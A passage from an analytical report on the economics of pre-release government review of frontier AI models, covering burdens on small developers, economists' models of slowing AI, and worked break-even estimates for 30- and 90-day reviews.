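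### Smaller developers

Much of the cost of a review is the same for a large company as for a small one. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million, that is about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 10% of a year's revenue for a start-up that makes $50 million annually. The start-up may also have only one product. If it spends $10 million a month, it will spend $30 million during a three-month review before it can sell anything, while a large developer keeps earning from its older models.

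Sheehan says that companies in China spend many employee hours on the required tests, which suggests that the paperwork is a real burden. But the regulator's list includes hundreds of services, so the burden doesn't seem to have kept smaller firms out of the market.

A threshold based on computing power and revenue, like Anthropic's, would exempt nearly all small developers. They might gain from the rule, because they could keep releasing models while the leaders waited. But many small companies build their products on a leading developer's model, so a delay to that model would delay them too. Small developers also learn from the leaders' releases, just as Chinese developers do.

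The rule would be hardest on a company about to cross the threshold. Such a company would face the full cost of a first review with little experience and fewer staff than its established rivals, so it might stay just below the threshold or sell itself to one of them. Sexton wants a review light enough not to deter responsible competitors. The government could do that by paying for the tests or charging in proportion to revenue, though either would need much more than CAISI's present budget.

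Exempting small developers also creates a safety risk. A small company can download a powerful open model and remove its safeguards by retraining it, which takes far less computing power than the original training. Casper expects the danger to come from open models and poorly protected closed ones, and some of their developers will be small. A threshold based only on money and computing power would miss them, so the authority would need a way to examine a small developer's model when tests suggest it is unusually dangerous.

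## Economic models of slowing AI

The estimates so far take the pace of AI progress as given and measure what people lose when a release comes later. Several economists and a philosopher have modelled the pace itself, which lets them include faster growth of the whole economy, a disaster that kills people who never used AI, and safety knowledge that builds up over time. Their results concern how fast developers build more capable AI, which a review before release may not change. If review delays every release by the same amount, developers keep building at the old pace while the authority decides.

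### Growth against extinction

The simplest model comes from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. An AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, compared with the 2% growth Americans are used to, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society has to choose how many years to run it. Jones, a Stanford economist, says openly that he made up the 1%. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as:

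growth per year > chance of extinction per year × value of a year of life

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. A 1% risk of death in the first year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, while AI raises consumption by 10%. As people get richer, they value staying alive more highly relative to further consumption. They should stop using AI when the ratio reaches 10, because the loss from the risk then equals the gain in consumption.

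How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The ratio then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 33%.

If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, death scores 0 and an average American life today scores 6. Doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7. Because the possible gain is so small, society should stop running the AI after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not run the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right, because the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption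 and the AI adds only 10%.

In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than wealth, because each extra year counts in full and isn't limited by the ceiling on wellbeing. By his formula with γ at 2, a future without AI is worth 325 units. Growth of 10% would raise that to 342, but a 4.9% risk of losing everything would cancel the gain. If AI also cut the ordinary death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, the future would be worth 458 units.

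Jones mentions that AI could become safer while society waits, but he does not model this. His formula can still show how much safer AI would have to become to justify the wait. Suppose γ is 2 and AI would halve the death rate. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from 10% to below about 9.5%. If AI would only speed up growth, a reduction from 4% to about 3.9% is enough, because people lose much less by waiting.

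He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risks.

### People who die while waiting

Since longer lives change Jones's answer so much, it matters how many people would die before a delayed AI arrived. The philosopher Bostrom focuses mainly on these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could develop treatments that reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

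On average, these people have about 40 years left. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once therefore lengthens the average life if:

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%, but that cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the treatments added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

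The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it isn't evidence against a short wait. Bostrom's timing models do allow for a short wait, and they assume that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before launch. Under that assumption, if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year of safety work lengthens lives only if it brings the risk below about 18%. But the assumption overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the year of safety work would only have to bring the risk below about 19.4%.

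In Bostrom's model, the best delay before launch is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves very fast, a few months are enough. If it hardly improves, people die during the delay with almost no reduction in risk. When the risk is extreme and safety does not improve, it is best never to launch.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study that system instead of guessing at its design. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. Cutting a year from the earlier period saves as many lives as cutting a year from the pause but gives up less safety progress.

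He also models tests during the pause. He assumes that the system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%, and that a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. One pass lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a second lowers it to about 12%, before counting any improvements in safety. A decision-maker can then launch early if the system keeps passing, or hold it back if it keeps failing. Waiting is again valuable for the information it provides, but here the reviewers also make the system safer in the meantime.

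The best date to launch superintelligence differs between people. Someone aged 85 may not live through a five-year pause, while someone aged 20 almost certainly will and has more years to lose in a catastrophe. A medical breakthrough that did not need superintelligence would be a reason to wait much longer. If the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching.

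Bostrom warns that real pauses could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help, and work may move to less careful developers. If computers keep improving during a pause, AI could advance dangerously fast afterward. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he has left out factors that anyone choosing a date would need to consider.

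### Learning before adopting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a less extreme danger, that misuse of a new technology might cause serious damage. In their model, sectors of the economy can adopt the technology at different times, and society learns about the risk over time. They find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up.

A made-up example shows why. A new AI would be worth $10 billion a year to translation companies and the same amount to power companies. There is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous flaw. If it does, the flaw would have a 50% chance each year of causing a disaster, which would cost translation companies $20 billion and power companies $500 billion.

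- Translation companies face an expected loss of $1 billion in the first year (10% × 50% × $20 billion), so they should adopt at once.
- Power companies face an expected loss of $25 billion, so they should wait.
- After a year without a disaster, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 5.3%. The power companies' expected loss is then about $13 billion, still too high.
- After two quiet years, the chance is 2.7% and the expected loss is about $7 billion, so they should adopt.

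Jones finds that delay can be best when the costs are somewhat irreversible, but the case for it fails if the damage is easy to undo. If the power companies could switch off the AI at the first sign of trouble and limit their loss to $50 billion, their expected first-year loss would be $2.5 billion, and they should adopt immediately.

The example also assumes that evidence arrives whether or not the power companies use the technology. If only their own use could reveal the flaw, they would learn nothing by waiting. Later work cited in Gan's paper on computing power (discussed below) finds that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. People learn from adoption only if somebody records the results, as the stent study suggests.

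Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress can call for slower adoption when the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Faster progress then makes lasting harm greater over the years, but it doesn't change the gain from adopting this year instead of next year.

Companies that ignore part of the damage they do to others will adopt AI too early. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally can't produce the best result, because translation companies and power companies should adopt AI at different times. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the economists tentatively prefer a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. An authority could tailor its approval of a general-purpose model by sector only if it could stop customers from using the model for unapproved purposes.

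### Paying for safety with computing power

In the power company example, evidence arrives without anyone having to produce it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models safety knowledge as something a developer has to produce with computing power. The developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research (making models stronger), 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers.

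The model covers the 18 months between an AI that can automate programming and one that outperforms the best human experts. Gan sets the chance that humans lose control of AI during this period at 75%. He takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are judgements, and he does not present them as estimates.

In the baseline, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of service. If the developer raises safety's share of computing power to a steady 14.8%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls further, to 51%, if safety's share starts above a third and drops back to 5% about halfway to the final level of capability. Early safety work does better because the knowledge gained reduces all later danger, and because customers lose less at the start, when the models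 are weaker.

If the starting probability is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Gan's model adds up the danger over time into a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Going from 75% to 51% reduces H from 1.39 to 0.71, and going from 25% to 14% reduces it from 0.29 to 0.15. The policy removes about half of the danger in each case, so the second result is not separate evidence that it works.

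The reduction comes mainly from an assumption about how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict safety regime would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan reads this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues with its usual 5% of computing power. The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calls that reading a modelling assumption. To reproduce the fall to 40%, each month of ordinary safety work has to reduce all later danger by about 8%. If safety research were a tenth as productive and the starting probability were still 75%, the steady 14.8% share would lower it to about 73%, instead of 58%.

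The baseline also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. When Gan assumes instead that the danger continues, the probability of catastrophe under the chosen steady policy is 99%.

Capability research keeps its 50% of the computing power, so every advance arrives on its original date and none of the fall from 75% to 51% comes from slowing AI. Taking the computing power from capability research instead would delay progress by about 0.11 months for each percentage point. It would also cut the danger by about 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because safety researchers would have more time before each advance. But customers would wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research no longer needs at the end.

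Whether slowing research is the cheaper option depends partly on how much computing power research already uses. In Gan's baseline, it is cheaper once research uses more than 64% of computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research alone may be below 64%.

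### Racing companies

Gan models a single regulated developer and represents its rivals as a deadline. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model the rivals directly in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In their model, each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. Splitting the same total resources among more companies leads them to put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

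When the market is large enough, companies race to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Suppose two companies would each gain 10 by building safe AGI first and lose 100 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 20% whoever wins. A company that drops out while its rival continues expects to lose 20. If it stays in, it has a 50% chance of winning and expects to lose only 16. Both would be better off if neither built AGI, but each has a reason to continue if it expects the other to.

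In the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the paper, Bueno de Mesquita says that common rules can relieve the pressure on companies to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A rule that bound only one company would not help much, because the others would still race. This could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical market size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer improve welfare only in some circumstances.

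### Why the answers differ

The widest gap in acceptable risk, between Jones's 4.9% and Bostrom's 97%, comes mostly from their assumptions about lifespans. Jones's figure is for AI that makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives, while Bostrom's is for AI that lets them live for 1,400 years. With more modest medical progress, they nearly agree. Jones accepts a 29% risk if AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Bostrom's formula gives 33% if AI raises the remaining years of life from 40 to 60.

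They also treat future generations differently. Bostrom leaves them out, so later births do not make up for deaths during a delay. Jones includes them but gives later years less weight. When he reduces that discount, the result again depends on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not change the death rate, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because people in later generations would also live longer.

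The case for waiting depends on whether society can reduce the risk or learn more about it in the meantime. In Jones's model, the risk stays the same however long society waits, so stopping can be optimal but a short pause never is. Bostrom and Gan both expect safety research to lower the risk, while Acemoglu and Lensman expect society to learn how large it is. Someone who thinks current safety research achieves little therefore has less reason to trust Bostrom's case for a pause and Gan's 51% figure, but could still accept Acemoglu and Lensman's argument.

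Staying at the present level of technology may also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if risky technologies already exist, faster development can reduce the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and making people rich enough to pay for safety. Suppose existing dangers carry a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, and advanced AI would remove them. A five-year delay would then add a risk of about 1%, so it would lower the total risk only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. In Jones's comparison, a world without AI faces no risk of extinction, which may make stopping look safer than it is.

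### From pace to release

In Gan's model, danger depends on how capable the frontier is and how much safety knowledge exists. A review that kept new models from customers but left the developer's use of computing power unchanged would affect neither. Customers would lose services, and the probability of catastrophe would stay at 75%. The review could reduce the danger if the developer used the idle computing power for safety research, but the developer could just as easily use it for capability research and speed up the next model.

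Bostrom's pause after a system is ready looks more like a review before release. But his model assumes that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. He also considers a single pause before an enormous change, whereas an approval rule would impose a short wait on every frontier model, most of which will neither end ageing nor cause human extinction. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the harm from an ordinary review by multiplying its length by 170,000 deaths a day.

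Acemoglu and Lensman's argument applies more directly because they model when people start to use a technology, and a review delays that. But the delay helps only if useful evidence emerges during it.

Approval could also affect the pace of development indirectly. A company that expects the authority to refuse an unsafe model gains less from finishing first, so it has more reason to spend on safety. This incentive weakens if the company can still profit from using the model internally. If review delays accumulate, development slows and the economic models of slowing AI become more relevant. However, the slowdown would depend on how long reviews take rather than on a deliberate weighing of growth, deaths and safety research.

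## A worked estimate for reviews of 30 and 90 days

Comparing what users lose from a delay with what a review might prevent gives a rough idea of how likely a disaster must be for a review to be worth its cost. The estimate here is only an illustration, because several of its inputs are assumptions. It starts with the $97 billion a year of consumer surplus that Collis estimated for American users of generative AI in 2024.

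### One model, delayed once

Suppose a new model would add 10% to that surplus, or $9.7 billion a year. The cost of delaying it is:

- for 30 days, $9.7 billion × 30/365, or about $0.8 billion;
- for 90 days, $9.7 billion × 90/365, or about $2.4 billion.

If a new model added 10% to the $183 billion a year that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated for July 2026, a 30-day delay would cost $1.5 billion and a 90-day delay $4.5 billion. The 10% is probably high. The surveys suggested that each new leading model adds very roughly $6 billion a year, which would make a 30-day delay cost $0.5 billion, but the total has grown since 2024.

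The cost of delay then gives the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost of delay ÷ (share of the harm that review prevents × size of the loss)

If a disaster would cost $100 billion and a review would always prevent it, a 30-day delay breaks even when a given model would have a 0.8% chance of causing the disaster without review. If the review prevents only one such disaster in four, the break-even chance rises to 3.2%. For a $1 trillion disaster, the two figures are 0.08% and 0.32%. In the earlier example with 15 new models, each had a 2% chance of causing the disaster. For a $100 billion disaster, that would justify the review that always works but not the one that works a quarter of the time.

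A review is much harder to justify if the disaster it might prevent is smaller. American bills on frontier AI typically define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. If a disaster would cause $1 billion in damage, even a 30-day review that was certain to prevent it would be worth the delay only if the disaster had at least an 80% chance of happening otherwise. If the review prevented only one such disaster in four, the delay would not be worthwhile even if the disaster were otherwise certain. An event can therefore meet the bills' definition of a catastrophe and still be too small to justify delaying a valuable model by a month.

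### Is 90 days better than 30?

A 90-day review costs three times as much as a 30-day one, so it has to prevent three times as much harm to have the same break-even probability. But an authority choosing between them should compare the cost of the extra 60 days with the additional harm they prevent. Suppose 30 days of review prevent 25% of the harm from a $100 billion disaster and 90 days prevent 40%. The extra 60 days cost $1.6 billion and prevent another $15 billion of harm if the disaster would otherwise occur, so they are worthwhile only if its probability is above about 11%.

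If the chance is 7%, the 30-day review prevents an expected $1.75 billion of harm at a cost of $0.8 billion, for a net gain of about $0.95 billion. The 90-day review prevents $2.8 billion at a cost of $2.4 billion, so its net gain is only $0.4 billion. The 90-day review is better than no review, but the authority would do better to stop after 30 days.

### Every model delayed

Suppose a rule delays every frontier model by 30 days, and the value of the frontier doubles from $97 billion to $194 billion in a year. Users would lose 30 days' worth of that $97 billion increase, or about $8 billion a year. The loss would be the same if the increase came from ten new models that each added $9.7 billion.

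The surveys support slower growth than a doubling each year. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the total rose by $67 billion, or 58%. Much of the increase came from new users, many of whom might have joined anyway. The rise in value per user accounts for at most $31 billion of the increase. A constant 30-day lag would therefore cost between $2.6 billion and $5.5 billion a year. If the frontier was worth $183 billion and doubled in a year, the lag would cost $15 billion.

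The cost grows much faster if the lag accumulates. The table below assumes that the frontier's yearly value rises by $97 billion each year and that a new generation takes six months to build. For the case where the lag accumulates, it also assumes that work on each generation starts only after the previous generation's review has ended.

| Review | Yearly loss after 1 year | Yearly loss after 5 years | Total over 5 years |
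|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, constant lag | $8 billion | $8 billion | $40 billion |
| 30 days, accumulating lag | $14 billion | $68 billion | $171 billion |
| 90 days, constant lag | $24 billion | $24 billion | $120 billion |
| 90 days, accumulating lag | $32 billion | $160 billion | $400 billion |

A 30-day review whose delays accumulate therefore costs more over five years than a 90-day review whose delays do not.

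Developers would probably make up some of the lost time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei expected this research to recover part of the delay but by no means all. If half the delay from each 30-day review carried over to the next model, the five-year total would be about $110 billion.

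For a rule that covers every model, the break-even probability is the yearly chance of a disaster. With a constant 30-day lag and a review that prevents one disaster in four, it is 32% for a $100 billion disaster and 3.2% for a $1 trillion one. By the fifth year of an accumulating lag, the rule would break even only if there would otherwise be almost three $100 billion disasters a year, or a 27% yearly chance of a $1 trillion one. This estimate omits one benefit of an accumulating lag, since slower development would also postpone some of the dangers.

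### Which input matters most

The next table returns to a single model and varies the four inputs.

| Extra value of the model per year | Delay | Share of harm prevented | Size of loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.7 billion | 30 days | 100% | $100 billion | 0.8% |
| $9.7 billion | 30 days | 25% | $100 billion | 3.2% |
| $9.7 billion | 30 days | 5% | $100 billion | 16% |
| $9.7 billion | 90 days | 25% | $100 billion | 9.6% |
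| $1 billion | 30 days | 25% | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| $29 billion | 30 days | 25% | $100 billion | 9.6% |
| $9.7 billion | 30 days | 25% | $10 billion | 32% |
| $9.7 billion | 30 days | 25% | $1 trillion | 0.32% |
| $9.7 billion | 90 days | 25% | $1 trillion | 0.96% |

The break-even probability doubles if the model's value or the delay doubles, and halves if the loss or the share prevented doubles. The size of the loss therefore matters most, because it has the widest range of plausible values. It varies by a factor of 100 in the table, compared with a factor of three for the delay. It varies by a factor of more than 1,000 between the $1 billion in the American bills and the trillions that one AI insurer has suggested.

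Larger disasters are usually less likely, so assuming a larger loss does not necessarily strengthen the case for review. Raising the assumed loss from $100 billion to $1 trillion cuts the break-even probability to a tenth, but if the larger disaster is also a tenth as likely, the case for review is unchanged.

### What the estimate leaves out

Including companies' profits would raise the cost of delay. Collis estimates that about 93% of the gains from generative AI in 2024 went to consumers, which would make profits a minor correction, but developers are much larger now. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11% on its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. If a new model would have raised its sales by 10%, a 30-day delay would lose about $550 million in revenue. At an 11% margin, the lost profit would be $60 million, but it could be much closer to $550 million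 because many of the company's costs don't fall when its sales do. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it has to pay however its business performs. The loss to society would be smaller than Anthropic's if some of the sales moved to competitors.

Counting benefits outside the United States also raises the cost of delay. If foreign users together gain as much from the new model as Americans do, the cost of a 30-day delay doubles to $1.6 billion. For a $100 billion loss, a quarter of which review would prevent, the break-even probability rises from 3.2% to 6.4%. Counting damage worldwide but benefits only in the United States therefore overstates the case for review.

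Delays to research and medicine could matter more than either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out any change in the rate of scientific discovery, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a late frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy. Nobody has a good estimate of this loss. In the earlier invented example, a model that was better at diagnosis saved 100 lives a month. At $14.2 million per statistical life, a 30-day delay would cost another $1.4 billion, almost twice the lost consumer surplus, although users who value good medical advice may already have included part of that in their survey answers. The high version of the example, with 2,700 lives a month, adds $38 billion. A review that prevents only a quarter of the harm from a $100 billion disaster would save at most $25 billion, so no probability of that disaster could justify the delay.

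The review itself costs far less than the delay. If CAISI had the $100 million a year that Sexton wants and reviewed ten models, it would spend $10 million on each, about 1% of the cost of a 30-day delay. More funding could reduce the total cost. If a 30-day lag on every model costs $8 billion a year, each day of lag costs about $270 million, so an extra $100 million a year would pay for itself if it shortened every review by nine hours. Most of the money would have to go to staff. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, running tests takes comparatively little computing power, and the harder problem is hiring experts whom AI companies can pay more.

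While one company's model is under review, users and criminals can turn to another company's. This reduces both what users lose from the delay and the harm that the review prevents.

If the review permanently blocked 5% of safe models, and each blocked model would have been useful for a year, the average cost per model would rise from $0.8 billion to about $1.2 billion, and the break-even probability from 3.2% to about 5%.

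The risk of extinction very strongly favors review. Even for a disaster that killed a billion people but did not cause extinction, a 30-day review that prevented a quarter of the harm would break even if the disaster's probability were about 1 in 4 million, which is too small for anyone to measure. However, the review could prevent almost none of the harm if the danger came from internal deployment.

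### Cheaper ways to review

An authority has little control over the size of a disaster, but it can choose a review design that costs users less. The table compares some designs over a year, assuming a $100 billion disaster and a frontier that gains $97 billion of yearly value. A plain 30-day review of every model prevents a quarter of the harm. The other rows depend on invented assumptions, explained below.

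| Design | Cost per year | Share of harm prevented | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review of every model | $8.0 billion | 25% | 32% |
| Review alongside the developer's tests | $2.7 billion | 25% | 11% |
| 30-day deadline, then automatic release | $8.0 billion | 12.5% | 64% |
| 30-day deadline, with an extension for late cases | $9.6 billion | 25% | 38% |
| Early access for selected users | $4.0 billion | 20% | 20% |
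| Review only above a capability threshold | $4.0 billion | 22.5% | 18% |

**Review alongside the developer's tests.** The second row assumes that 20 of the 30 days overlap with testing the developer would have done anyway, so each model is ten days late. *Certified Safe* proposes starting during training, when the regulator and the developer would agree on the conditions the model must meet for release and the experiments that would prove it meets them. Only the experiments would then remain to be done after training.

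That design also requires the regulator's permission before training begins, so late approval would delay development. If developers waited ten days for permission every six months, the delays would accumulate, and during the second year the yearly cost would exceed that of a plain 30-day review. The regulator could avoid this by considering the application while the developer prepares the training run.

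OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI had not finished evaluating it by a deadline. This would cap the wait and make planning easier. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would be weakest when evaluators were most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

The table assumes that a fifth of models are still under review after 30 days, and that they account for half of the harm the review would have prevented, since difficult cases tend to take longest. Releasing these models automatically halves the benefit of the review, and users wait just as long as under a plain 30-day rule. Extending their reviews by 30 days raises the average delay to 36 days and keeps the full benefit. If the late cases were no more dangerous than the rest, the two options would be almost equally good, with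 break-even probabilities of 40% for automatic release and 38% for the extension.

Giving a minority of users early access could remove a large part of the cost of delay if the new model's extra value is as concentrated as the value of existing AI. In March 2026, the average user valued AI at $124.50 a month, but half of users valued it at about $11 or less, and that half accounted for at most 5% of the total value.

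Choosing the right minority of users for early access is harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that regular users valued AI about $37 a month more at the median than infrequent users did, while a paid subscription added only $3 after adjusting for use and other characteristics. Neither regular use nor a subscription shows that a person can be trusted with a dangerous model. The table assumes that users who account for half the value get the model immediately, and that misuse and leaks among them reduce the share of harm that review prevents from 25% to 20%. If that share fell to 12.5%, early access would be no better than making everyone wait.

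*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. That might work for a few dozen large organisations, but not for the general public. Sexton would give access first to people who defend critical infrastructure. They might account for little of the consumer value, but early access could give them time to fix weaknesses and so increase the share of harm prevented.

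Suppose a capability threshold limits review to the two most capable of ten new models each year, and these two account for 90% of the danger. The most capable models are probably also the most valuable, so the table assumes that these two provide half of the year's gain. If all ten were equally valuable, the cost would fall to $1.6 billion a year and the break-even probability to 7%, both less than half the table's figures.

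A threshold saves this much only if developers know which models it covers. The thresholds in the American government's voluntary framework are classified, according to The Next Web. A developer that can't tell whether its next model will be covered may have to allow 30 days for every release, and users would lose much of the saving.

An authority could also combine these designs. If it reviewed only the two most capable models, ran 20 of the 30 days alongside the developer's own tests and gave early access to the users who account for half the value, the review would cost about $0.7 billion a year. On the same assumptions, it would prevent 18% of the harm. It would break even if the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster were 3.7%, compared with 32% for the plain review.
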